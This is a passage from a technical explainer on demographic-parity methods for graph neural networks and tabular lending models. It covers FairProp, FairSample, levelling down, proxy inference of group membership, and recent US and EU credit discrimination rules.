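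Suppose an applicant has 19 neighbours in group A and one in group B, and only the second number counts. Half of the draws then land on the neighbour from group B. But the sampler draws with replacement and drops repeats, so this neighbour enters the average once, alongside about eight people from group A. Group B's share rises only from 5% of all neighbours to about 11% of those sampled. With four more neighbours from group B, it would be about 36% of those sampled, so the sampler needs the extra edges to come close to balance.

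The table separates the effect of these changes from the effect of the penalty. It gives decision gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations over five splits. The columns without graph changes repeat the GraphSAGE results from the previous section.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Neither | Graph changes only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 6.6 ± 2.1 | 5.7 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |
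| Pokec-n, region | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.1 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 2.4 ± 2.1 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 1.3 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 | 7.5 ± 3.0 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |

In the two rows with large gaps, the graph changes alone removed about one point of the gap, and the penalty alone removed 3.6 to 4.5. Adding the graph changes to the penalty removed another 1.0 point on Pokec-z by region and 2.8 on Pokec-n by gender, though each of these reductions is less than twice its standard error. Accuracy varied by at most 1.2 points within a row. FairSample therefore looks useful as a supplement to a penalty but does poorly as a replacement.

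The new edges probably contributed little. On Pokec-n by gender, FairSample without them had the same accuracy, gap and standard deviations as the full method, probably because the search over the number of edges to add, which included zero, had returned zero. On Pokec-z by region, leaving out the edges raised the gap only from 1.1 to 1.5 points.

Balanced sampling alone did not help either. Cong and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that gives each group among a person's neighbours the same total chance of being picked. Without a penalty, this rule left gaps of 6.6 points on Pokec-z by region and 11.0 on Pokec-n by gender, almost the same as with ordinary sampling. On Pokec-z, where 96% of edges stay within a region, many people may have had no neighbours from the other region to pick. This does not explain the gender result, because those neighbourhoods are already mixed.

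FairSample takes little compute. On Pokec-z by gender, it trained in 32 seconds, compared with 22 for GraphSAGE with a penalty. Two older methods, EDITS and FairAdj, learn a separate parameter for every edge and ran out of memory on every graph except the small NBA one. FairSample also tolerated wrong group labels fairly well. With 22% of them flipped at random, the gap was 0.9 points on Pokec-z by region and 5.2 on Pokec-n by gender. A lender that samples neighbours in the same way for new applicants still needs to know the neighbours' groups.

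Researchers disagree on which edges to strengthen. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) reduces the weight of edges between groups, the opposite of what FairSample does on a segregated graph. In the earlier lender example with 20 neighbours per applicant, mixing leaves 83% of the gap in feature averages. Halving the weight of edges between groups would leave 91%, while giving each applicant in group B four more edges to group A would leave about 61%.

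FnRGNN also includes penalties on the network's internal representations and on its predictions, and these may well account for its results. On Pokec-z, with users grouped by region, FnRGNN predicted how complete a user's profile was with a mean squared error of 0.06 and a gap of 0.017 between the groups' average predictions. A graph network with only a penalty on the difference in averages had a smaller gap, 0.008, but an error of 0.43. Park and Lim also found that the spread of this network's predictions differed much more between the groups than FnRGNN's did.

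### Correcting the averages at every step

The other approach leaves the edges alone and works on what passes along them. It starts from APPNP, a graph network that separates prediction from averaging. An ordinary neural network first produces a starting value for each person from that person's own data. The model then repeats this step, typically ten times:

new value = (1 − γ) × neighbourhood average + γ × starting value

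With γ at 0.1, nine tenths of each new value comes from the neighbourhood average, which includes the person's own current value. Repeating the step solves the smoothing problem of finding values that stay close to the starting values but differ little between linked people. A designer can therefore change the averaging by changing this problem.

FMP, from Jiang, Han and colleagues, adds a parity term to that problem. As Kariotakis and Konar describe it, the term is the absolute gap in predicted probabilities, and each layer takes a step that reduces both roughness and the gap. The model therefore applies the parity term every time it makes a prediction, not only during training as with an ordinary penalty. But probabilities are a nonlinear function of the values being smoothed, so the problem is no longer convex and the steps may not reach the best solution.

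Kariotakis and Konar avoid this difficulty in FairProp, published in October 2026, by equalising the averages of the values themselves. After each smoothing step, the model corrects every person's value:

corrected value = new value + average over everyone − average over the person's group

If the lender's group A averages 0.50, group B averages 0.30 and the overall average is 0.44, the correction lowers every value in group A by 0.06 and raises every value in group B by 0.14, so both groups average 0.44. The values are usually lists of numbers, and the correction works the same way on each number. The correction has no parameters to train, and gradients pass through it easily because it only adds and subtracts averages.

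A single correction after the last step would also make the group averages equal, but it would shift everyone in a group by the same amount, wherever they are in the graph. Correcting at every step lets the next round of smoothing take the correction into account. The model then approaches the smoothest set of values that has equal group averages, and the shift differs between people.

For example, four applicants might be linked in a chain, A1–A2–B1–B2, with a gap of 0.20 after ordinary smoothing and γ at 0.1. One correction at the end lowers A1 and A2 by 0.10 each. With repeated corrections, A1 ends up 0.12 lower and A2 only 0.08 lower, and group B rises by matching amounts. A2 falls less because its neighbour B1 rises.

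Kariotakis and Konar also object that a single correction moves the smaller group's scores further than the larger group's, as in the simplest case for λ. They call this a fairness criterion "satisfied unfairly". That is debatable for the lender, since the larger shift raises group B's scores. But the smaller group's predictions do change the most, and its error rate probably does too.

The paper proves that the repeated steps converge to the unique best solution and that each step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. At γ = 0.1 that factor is at most 0.9, so up to 35% of the original error could remain after ten steps under this guarantee. The group averages, however, are exactly equal after every step.

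### Equal averages before a curved output

The final layer turns these values into probabilities, which can make equal group averages unequal. Suppose everyone in group A has a raw score of 1, while half of group B has −2 and half has 4. Both groups average 1. After a sigmoid, group A's average probability is 0.73 and group B's is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all of group A and half of group B.

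The bound in *FairProp* shows where such a gap comes from. For a yes/no prediction with one raw score per person, it comes to:

gap in average probabilities ≤ ¼ × (gap in average raw scores + standard deviation in A + standard deviation in B)

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. FairProp makes the first term zero, but the spread within groups can still produce a gap. In the example, the standard deviations are 0 and 3, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.75, but the actual gap is 0.18. The bound does not cover the decision gap, which is 0.50 here.

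When the model predicts a quantity and its last layer is linear, the spread terms disappear and the gap in average predictions is exactly zero. Kariotakis and Konar report a gap of 0.000 on all three of their regression datasets. A random test sample would show a small gap by chance, so they probably measured it over everyone in the graph, the same people whose averages the correction equalises. The correction barely reduced accuracy on the two Pokec graphs. On a graph of 1,000 German loan applicants, it raised the mean absolute error in predicted credit scores from 0.404 to 0.481. Allowing a small difference between the group averages lowered the error to 0.448.

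### FairProp's results and what it needs to know

For yes/no predictions, Kariotakis and Konar averaged 20 runs on each dataset. The table gives accuracy and the decision gap, both in percent.

| Data and sensitive attribute | APPNP | FairProp |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, age | 80.9 / 3.5 ± 0.7 | 80.8 / 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| Recidivism, race | 67.1 / 18.4 ± 0.3 | 66.8 / 3.5 ± 0.4 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 67.6 / 5.2 ± 0.6 | 67.2 / 0.7 ± 0.3 |
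| Pokec-n, gender | 67.7 / 6.6 ± 0.9 | 67.3 / 0.2 ± 0.2 |

FairProp closed most of the gap on every dataset and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. These results are much clearer than FairSample's because the reductions are many times larger than the variation between runs. The 3.5-point gap that remains on Recidivism, which covers 6,172 defendants, illustrates that groups with equal averages can still receive different decisions.

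FMP did less well in the same tests. Its gap on Pokec-n was 1.7 points, but its accuracy fell to 65.3%, and on Credit and Recidivism its gaps were no smaller than APPNP's. The researchers who ran this comparison developed a competing method, and they say FMP is very sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have helped. FairGAT, which gives less weight to edges that contribute to the gap, was more accurate than FairProp on both Pokec graphs, at 69.4% and 68.6%, with gaps of about 2 points.

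Kariotakis and Konar tested 18 methods, but none was APPNP with an ordinary parity penalty. Their results therefore show that FairProp improves on an uncorrected network, not that it improves on a penalised one. A lender can test this by training APPNP with the penalty at a range of λ values and checking whether any of the models has a parity gap as small as FairProp's at the same accuracy.

FairProp also needs each person's group at prediction time, because the correction subtracts the average of that person's group. If two applicants both have a value of 0.50 before the correction, the one in group A ends up with 0.44 and the one in group B with 0.64. This is close to giving each group its own threshold, which the law may restrict. A model with a parity penalty can use group membership only during training. FairProp cannot score an applicant whose group is unknown unless the lender guesses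 it, and a wrong guess moves the score in the wrong direction.

### A partial correction

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar but more gradual method. It starts from the observation that repeated averaging works as a filter. Differences between close neighbours fade within a few steps, but those between parts of the graph with few links between them last much longer. So the difference between groups lasts when people link mostly within their own group.

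The simplest version adds a term to each smoothing step to remove a fixed share of the current gap. If the lender's gap is 0.20 and the share is one half, the term lowers group A's values by 0.03 and raises group B's by 0.07, which is half of FairProp's correction. The other two versions find the slow-fading patterns in the graph that correlate with group membership and make them fade faster. All three let the lender set the strength of the correction, trading parity against accuracy much as it does with λ.

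They prove that the gap in averages shrinks to zero if the smoothing continues for long enough. But the proof covers only the smoothing, and the trained network also transforms the data at each layer and has a limited number of layers. Like FairProp, the method needs everyone's group label when it makes predictions.

The experiments are less convincing than FairProp's. The table gives percentages averaged over all their datasets for one version of their network and for a model that ignores the graph.

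| Model | Accuracy | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, unmodified | 58.5 ± 17.0 | 11.4 ± 15.2 |
| With part of the gap subtracted | 66.9 ± 4.9 | 5.1 ± 8.8 |
| With slow patterns filtered | 70.2 ± 3.6 | 6.0 ± 5.3 |
| Reweighted training records, no graph | 70.3 ± 4.5 | 5.2 ± 5.1 |

Both corrections roughly halved the average gap, but the variation was about as large as the gaps. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues decline to claim that their models beat the best existing ones. Reweighting the training records, a simple method from 2009 that uses no edges, did as well as the better of the two corrected networks. A lender should check that the graph is worth using before choosing how to correct a graph model.

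### Parity for predicted links

Some graph models predict links instead of labels. A social network, for example, may suggest contacts by estimating how likely two people are to connect. Parity then compares pairs of people:

link gap = |average predicted probability for pairs in the same group − average for pairs in different groups|

Researchers usually compute the demographic-parity gap from probabilities, because link-prediction models rank possible links and have no natural threshold. A model that recommends people mainly to members of their own group has a large gap, and its recommendations could deepen the segregation in the network.

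The measure does not compare outcomes between the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and the average link probability is 0.8 for pairs within group A, 0.2 for pairs within group B and 0.5 for mixed pairs. Same-group pairs average 0.5, the same as mixed pairs, so the link gap is zero. But people in group A have an average probability of 0.65 across all their possible contacts, compared with 0.35 for people in group B.

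Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, add a penalty to the usual loss for link prediction, weighted by λ. For each group, it compares predicted links within the group and to everyone else, after allowing for the number of people on each side:

penalty = sum over groups of |links within the group / size of the group − links to others / number of others|

"Links" here are summed probabilities, counted from each person's side. If a model reproduced the lender's example graph exactly, group A's 700 people would have 13,300 links within the group and 700 to group B's 300 people. The term for group A would be |13,300/700 − 700/300|, or about 16.7. If links ignored group membership, it would be |9,800/700 − 4,200/300|, which is zero. The penalty is stricter than the link gap. It is not zero in the example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, because links within each group occur at a different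 rate from links between the groups.

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairWire with FairProp on three citation networks. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a real link above a missing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number after the slash is the link gap.

| Network | APPNP | FairProp | FairWire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.908 / 0.031 | 0.897 / 0.003 | 0.811 / 0.000 |
| Citeseer | 0.885 / 0.014 | 0.875 / 0.002 | 0.817 / 0.000 |
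| Pubmed | 0.957 / 0.081 | 0.942 / 0.003 | 0.917 / 0.001 |

On Cora, FairWire's ranking accuracy was 0.097 lower than APPNP's, a loss of almost a quarter of APPNP's advantage over guessing. FairProp removed nine tenths of the fairness gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.011. The FairWire result comes from one setting, and a smaller λ might have kept more accuracy.

Removing the last few thousandths of the gap hurt FairProp's performance too. Kariotakis and Konar added a term that shrinks the spread within groups, which is the remaining source of the gap according to their bound. The gap fell to zero only once the ranking had collapsed. With equal group averages and no spread, everyone has the same representation, so the model cannot tell one possible link from another.

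These networks are also a weak test of fairness between people, because the nodes are scientific papers and the "sensitive attribute" is whether a paper's topic number is odd or even. The base-rate objection also applies to pairs. In a real social network, people may have good reasons to connect within their group, and a perfect predictor of those connections would violate link parity.

### Models that predict from other rows

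Some models for ordinary tables also combine data about different people, without a graph. One example is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. The lender supplies past applicants with known outcomes as context, together with the new applicants, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. The past applicants play a role similar to neighbours in a graph, because the model gives each of them a learned weight.

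A lender that uses such a model as supplied has no training loss to add a parity penalty to unless it fine-tunes the model. Without fine-tuning, it can change the context or adjust the thresholds afterwards.

The effect of the context is easiest to see in a model that averages past outcomes and gives 90% of the weight to the applicant's own group. If 50% of past applicants in group A and 30% in group B repaid, the average predictions are 0.48 for group A and 0.32 for group B. Choosing a context in which 44% of each group repaid would bring both averages to 0.44. But if only 30% of new applicants in group B repay, the model's predictions for them would be far too high.

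Real models weigh the context in more complicated ways, so the lender has to measure the decision gap directly. Even a model fine-tuned with a penalty can change its predictions when the context changes. The lender should therefore repeat the measurement whenever it replaces the past applicants it supplies as context.

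## Finding out who bears the change and whether the model infers group membership

The decision gap compares totals, so it can't show which applicants gained or lost a loan when the lender added a penalty. Suppose two penalised models each approve 44% of both groups. The lender compares them with its original model, which approved 350 people in group A and 90 in group B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
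| Group A, approvals lost | 42 | 100 |
| Group A, approvals gained | 0 | 58 |
| Group B, approvals lost | 0 | 18 |
| Group B, approvals gained | 42 | 60 |
| Decisions changed | 84 | 236 |

Both models have a decision gap of zero, but Model 2 changes almost three times as many decisions and takes loans away from 18 people in the group the lender wanted to help.

### Which decisions change

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tested five parity methods on five datasets, including credit and bank marketing records. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy and parity, then recorded whose decisions each method changed compared with an ordinary network. Fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had a changed decision under every method. On the credit data, the share was below 2%. A single unusual method can bring this share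 close to zero, so it is a strict measure.

Which people were affected also varied from run to run. Adversarial training, the closest of the five to a parity penalty, changed 11.6% of decisions on Adult in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had a changed decision in all ten runs. On COMPAS the figures were 16.5% and 1.5%. Some of this variation is ordinary, because networks trained without any penalty also give some people different decisions from run to run.

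Many changes to predictions did not improve parity. On the Adult dataset, over 37% of the changes under one method gave a man a positive prediction or a woman a negative one, similar to the 58 and 18 in Model 2.

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, offer a partial explanation. They estimate how removing one training record i would change the score of another person j:

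change in j's score ≈ (step size / n) × similarity of i and j × (slope of prediction loss at i + λ × slope of penalty at i)

Here n is the number of records, and two people are similar if parameter changes that move one score also move the other. The formula applies only to penalties that split into one term per record. It implies that when a penalty raises the scores of group B's records, it also raises the scores of people in group A with similar features. Someone in group B whose features are more typical of group A may see their score stay the same or fall.

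### What the unequal shift means

In the derivation for λ, closing a score gap of 0.20 raised every score in group B by 0.14 and lowered every score in group A by 0.06. The scores in each group move by a total of 42 (300 × 0.14 and 700 × 0.06), but each score in group B, the smaller group, moves more than twice as far.

This difference comes only from the groups' sizes. If group A had 300 applicants and group B had 700, group A's scores would fall by 0.14 and group B's would rise by 0.06. The smaller group's scores therefore change more per person, rising if they started lower and falling if they started higher.

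For this lender, the larger shift brings group B more loans but makes group B's scores less reliable. If the original averages matched real repayment rates, the new average of 0.44 overstates group B's chance of repaying by 14 percentage points and understates group A's by 6. The average squared error rises by 0.0196 in group B and by 0.0036 in group A. Whether people in group B are better off depends on what happens to those who receive a loan and then default.

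### The pull towards the larger group

With squared error, the two groups meet at the weighted average of 0.44. If training counts wrong decisions instead, the smaller group may have to move the whole way. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove this under four assumptions:

- The model minimises its error rate while keeping a measure of disparity at or below a limit ε.
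- The model can apply any rule to the features and the sensitive attribute, including a random one.
- The features and the sensitive attribute together determine the label with certainty.
- One group makes up more than half of the population, with a share of ½ + δ.

For yes/no decisions, the result is:

|any group's selection rate − majority's base rate| ≤ (½ + 1/(4δ)) × ε

With two groups, the theorem's disparity measure is twice the decision gap. The lender's δ is 0.2, so the factor in brackets is 1.75. If the lender permits a gap of 1 point, ε is 0.02, and both selection rates must lie within 3.5 points of group A's base rate of 50%. At exact parity, both equal 50%. If the majority were only 51% of the population, the factor would be 25.5 and the theorem would barely constrain the selection rates, because the same permitted gap would let them differ from the base rate by up to 51 points.

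When both groups have the same selection rate between 30% and 50%, raising it by one point corrects seven mistakes in group A and adds three in group B. The best common rate is therefore 50%, which leaves 60 mistakes, all in group B. If the group sizes were reversed, the best rate would be 30%, and the lender would refuse 60 people in group A who would have repaid.

The assumption of certainty matters most, because no lender knows exactly who will repay. Lei and colleagues extend the theorem to uncertain labels, but their loss rewards approving an applicant 60% of the time if that applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, which doesn't match a lender that approves everyone above a threshold. The extension also requires an applicant's features to multiply the chance of each outcome by the same factor in every group. With yes/no labels and unequal base rates, a set of features found in both groups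 can meet that condition only if it adds no information about repayment beyond group membership. Lei and colleagues say they could not check the condition on their data, and that the theory does not cover cross-entropy. For penalties based on mutual information or maximal correlation, they prove a weaker version that limits only the average difference across groups.

Their experiments still show a strong pull. They sampled Adult so that 80% of the people were men, and COMPAS so that 80% were non-white, then trained neural networks with a penalty on a smoothed decision gap. The table gives the share of each group predicted positive, meaning high income in Adult and reoffending in COMPAS. The last column shows the results with their remedy.

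| | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men (80%) | 26.0% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| Adult, women (20%) | 7.7% | 22.7% | 15.4% |
| COMPAS, non-white (80%) | 54.0% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
| COMPAS, white (20%) | 25.3% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

With the penalty alone, the minority's rate rose to match the majority's, which hardly changed. Accuracy fell by less than two points on both datasets, so the drop was little indication that the model now predicted reoffending for twice as many white defendants. The result was worse in a test on CelebA, where the network predicted a person's sex, hair colour was the sensitive attribute and 80% of the people were blond. A mutual-information penalty raised the share of non-blond people labelled female from 57.3% to 98.8%.

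The remedy, SA-DRO, trains against the least favourable mix of groups within a set distance of the real one. It alternates between adjusting the model to lower the penalised loss and adjusting the groups' weights to raise it, which usually gives more weight to the group with more errors. In the lender's case with perfect knowledge, when both groups have a 50% approval rate, all the errors are in group B, so its weight grows. If the permitted distance is large enough, the shared approval rate settles at 40%, where each group has an error rate of 10% and total mistakes have risen from 60 to 100.

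SA-DRO divides the change more evenly between the groups, but that does not always help the disadvantaged one. On Adult, it cut women's rate of positive predictions from 22.7% to 15.4%, because the men's rate no longer raised it as much.

Lei and colleagues also divided the Adult dataset among four clients that trained one model together, three with mostly men's records and one with mostly women's. With the penalty, the joint model's accuracy for the client with mostly women's records was 74.8%, compared with 79.0% for a model that this client trained alone with the same penalty. SA-DRO raised the joint model's accuracy for this client to 79.3%. A lender that pools data from several branches could similarly reduce accuracy for a branch whose customers differ from the rest.

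### Levelling down

The lender could reach parity by lowering group A's selection rate to 30%, but that takes loans from 140 people and gives none to group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off only to shrink the difference, with no benefit to anyone else. Approving 44% of each group is a less clear case. If the lender can fund only 440 loans, it has to make 42 fewer loans to group A to make 42 more to group B. If it can fund the 500 loans needed to approve half of each group, refusing those 42 people in group A helps nobody.

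Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that maximising accuracy under parity leads to levelling down. Changing the decision about a borderline applicant lowers expected accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to refuse borderline applicants in the favoured group as well as approve borderline applicants in the other. Lei and colleagues' theorem does not cover this effect because it assumes that labels are certain, which leaves no borderline applicants.

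To see the size of the effect, suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to about 0.71 in group B. A threshold of 0.5 gives the lender's usual selection rates of 50% and 30%. Counting every mistake equally, these are the two main options for parity:

| | Approvals lost in A | Approvals gained in B | Extra mistakes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes (both at 45%) | 33 | 46 | 6.6 |
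| Keep A at 50% and raise B | 0 | 60 | 8.6 |

About 17 of the 33 people refused in the first row would have repaid. The lender could avoid refusing any of the 33 if it accepted two more mistakes among 1,000 decisions, but a penalty on the gap does not favor that option during training.

Tests with real data show the same pattern. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn toolkit's introductory example on Adult with deeper decision trees, parity came from raising women's selection rate and lowering men's. An AIF360 example with German credit records behaved the same way. Krco and colleagues found that most of their parity methods worked on Adult mainly by moving men to the negative class. Two of the methods had similar accuracy and parity, but one selected about 9% of each sex and the other about 17%.

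Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta built a system to even out who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences that its compliance metrics measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

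Reports often give only the difference between groups, which hides who bears the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead. The lender could require a selection rate of at least 50% in both groups, which rules out reaching parity by refusing more of group A. A minimum makes sense only if a positive prediction benefits the person, as loan approval does. In the COMPAS example, a positive prediction means that the person is expected to reoffend, so the lender's minimum would become a maximum.

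### How a model can infer the group

A model that does not receive the sensitive attribute can raise scores in group B and lower them in group A only by using other features to tell the groups apart. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show the consequences with artificial hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair on average. With the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, the model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

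They repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The constraint changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose other features resembled the men's.

Neural networks can infer the group far more accurately from photographs. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with the squared gap in average sigmoid outputs as the penalty. They used every ordered pair of nine attributes, such as smiling, young and male, as prediction target and sensitive attribute. That gave 72 tasks, each with 12 values of λ. They then froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the network's last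 internal layer.

In 71 of the 72 tasks, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the network predicted whether a person was attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points to 98%. The researchers left out networks that had collapsed to nearly constant predictions.

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not that the decisions depend on it. To test that, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network with no penalty and two outputs, or heads. One head, f, scored the target, and the other, g, predicted sex. They combined the two:

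combined score = f + a₁ × g + a₂

Both heads are weighted sums of the same internal layer, so their combination is one too. The result has the same architecture as an ordinary network, but it explicitly changes the cut-off according to inferred sex. For the lender, let g be 1 for applicants who appear to belong to group B and 0 for those who appear to belong to group A, with a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = −0.2. The combined score is then positive when f exceeds −0.6 for applicants who appear to be in group B and 0.2 for those who appear to be in group A. Anyone with f between those values gets a loan only if the model infers that they belong to group B.

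With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the two-headed network agreed with the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained with a different seed did. The researchers then replaced each person's value of g with the median for the other sex. For the fairest models, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% after retraining with a new seed. Few decisions changed when the target was smiling, for which the penalty had cut the gap only from 15 points to 10.

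This is good evidence that the penalised networks behaved as if they set a different cut-off for each sex. But the swap was done in the two-headed copy, so it can't show what happened to a particular person in the penalised network. Photographs also reveal sex much more clearly than most loan applications reveal race or sex. A lender with weak proxies should expect its model to infer group membership less accurately and make more mistakes like those in the hair-length example.

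### Whether inference counts as different treatment

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a group through a neutral-looking practice without sufficient justification. Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from other features should be no less legally suspect than one that receives it as an input. They reject many researchers' assumption that leaving the attribute out of the inputs rules out disparate treatment.

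Lohaus and colleagues make this argument about education, employment and housing. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred characteristic, as in *Hunt v. Cromartie*, where the plaintiffs argued that officials had used location as a proxy for race. The paper's two-headed network uses different cut-offs depending on the sex it infers. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids using different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests. Courts also accept indirect evidence that similar people were systematically treated differently. Because the penalised network makes nearly the same decisions as the two-headed one, Lohaus and colleagues conclude that it probably breaks the same rule.

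They acknowledge that if the training labels were biased, two people with equal scores from the unpenalised model may not really be in similar positions, so treating them differently may be justified.

The main reply, from Kroll and colleagues' *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), is that building non-discrimination into a model's design is legally safer than correcting individual scores afterwards by race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues answer that this argument relies on nobody knowing how the model reaches its decisions, and their method can partly reveal this. Among legal scholars, Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, so using the protected attribute may sometimes be acceptable even at decision time. Bent argues that a fairness constraint itself shows an intent to treat groups differently, even if only training uses the attribute.

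The reply seems strongest when the features barely reveal the group, because there is then little systematic difference in treatment to find. But a penalty is also most likely to favour people for irrelevant features in that case. An employer who used the attribute directly could take the most experienced women first, whatever their hair length.

### The rules in late 2026

The main federal change for US lenders this year is a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB published the rule on 22 April 2026. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the rule covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and it took effect on 21 July.

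The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unequal results without intending to discriminate. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and that those words do not refer to effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had not taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. It remains unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

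The rule leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place, so the risk described by Lohaus and colleagues remains. But the regulator no longer treats unequal results alone as a violation, so a parity penalty now gives a lender less protection under this Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, adds that the rule practically eliminates for-profit credit programmes for historically underserved groups, which had offered lenders a more open way to pursue the same goal.

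The CFPB's Regulation B does not govern claims under other statutes, such as Title VII, which covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), so a mortgage lender can't rely on Regulation B alone.

EU law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services available to the public, prohibits both, but it permits a neutral practice that disadvantages an ethnic group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It also lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Lohaus and colleagues say that EU law gives more room than US law to correct indirect discrimination. That does not give a private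 lender general permission to set cut-offs by ethnicity, and whether a lender may do so may differ between countries.

### Checking approvals and probing for the attribute

To find out who bears the change, the lender should score the same held-out applicants with the unpenalised and penalised models, then count the approvals gained and lost in each group, as in the table for Models 1 and 2. It should also train a second unpenalised model with a new seed and count how many decisions differ from the first model's. If 15 people in group B lose approval when only the seed changes, most of the 18 losses under Model 2 could be ordinary variation between training runs.

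The counts should appear beside the total number of approvals and each group's selection rate before and after, so that readers can see any levelling down. Krco and colleagues also recommend measuring parity within smaller groups, such as age bands, and examining which features distinguish the people whose decisions changed. A short decision tree is enough to show whether most of the lost approvals fall on, say, self-employed applicants.

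For a neural network, the lender can then run a probe:

1. Freeze the trained network and record its last internal layer for applicants whose group is known.
2. Train a linear classifier on some of these applicants to predict their group, and test it on the others.
3. Repeat this for the network with λ at 0 and for each larger λ.
4. Compare how well the probe ranks group A above group B. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because always guessing group A is right 70% of the time.

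If the result rises, the penalty has made group membership easier to recover, and the next step is to check whether decisions depend on it. The lender can take applicants in group B with nearly equal scores from the unpenalised model and predict each one's group from the other features. If the penalised model approves 70% of those predicted to be in group B and 20% of those predicted to be in group A, its decisions depend on how closely applicants resemble group B. This check also works for logistic regression, which has no internal layer to probe.

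*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes an inspector that predicts a person's group from explanations of the model's decisions, such as how much each feature contributed to a score. If the inspector does better than chance, the paper takes this as proof that the model treats the groups differently. That conclusion is too strong for a lending model. If incomes differ between groups, the contribution of income to the score will differ too, even if the model applies one rule to everyone.

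All these checks need reliable group labels because inferred labels can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, as described earlier. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* proves that even exact parity between inferred groups does not guarantee parity between the real ones. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) recommends treating audits based on inferred race as diagnostic, not definitive.

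## Deciding between a penalty, a constraint and adjusted thresholds

A penalty is one way to narrow the gap between the lender's approval rates for different groups. The lender could instead set the largest gap it will accept and let the training program find the weight. It could train the model against a second network that is trained to predict each applicant's group. Or it could keep the model unchanged and give each group its own approval threshold.

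### Stating the gap instead of the weight

With a penalty, the lender chooses λ, the weight on the parity term, and finds out afterwards how large a gap remains. Constrained training works the other way round. The lender states a permitted gap ε, and the program looks for the lowest prediction loss among models whose gap is no larger. The simplest algorithm still adds λ times the gap to the loss, but it changes λ as training proceeds:

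new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (current gap − ε))

Here η is a step size. While the gap exceeds the limit, λ rises and strengthens the parity term. Once the gap is below the limit, λ falls. Researchers call λ a multiplier in this role. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that an ordinary penalty is the same algorithm with η set to zero.

The simplest case used earlier for λ shows the rule at work. The score gap starts at 0.20, the lender permits 0.05, η is 0.1, and the model adapts fully after each update:

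| Updates | λ | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.164 |
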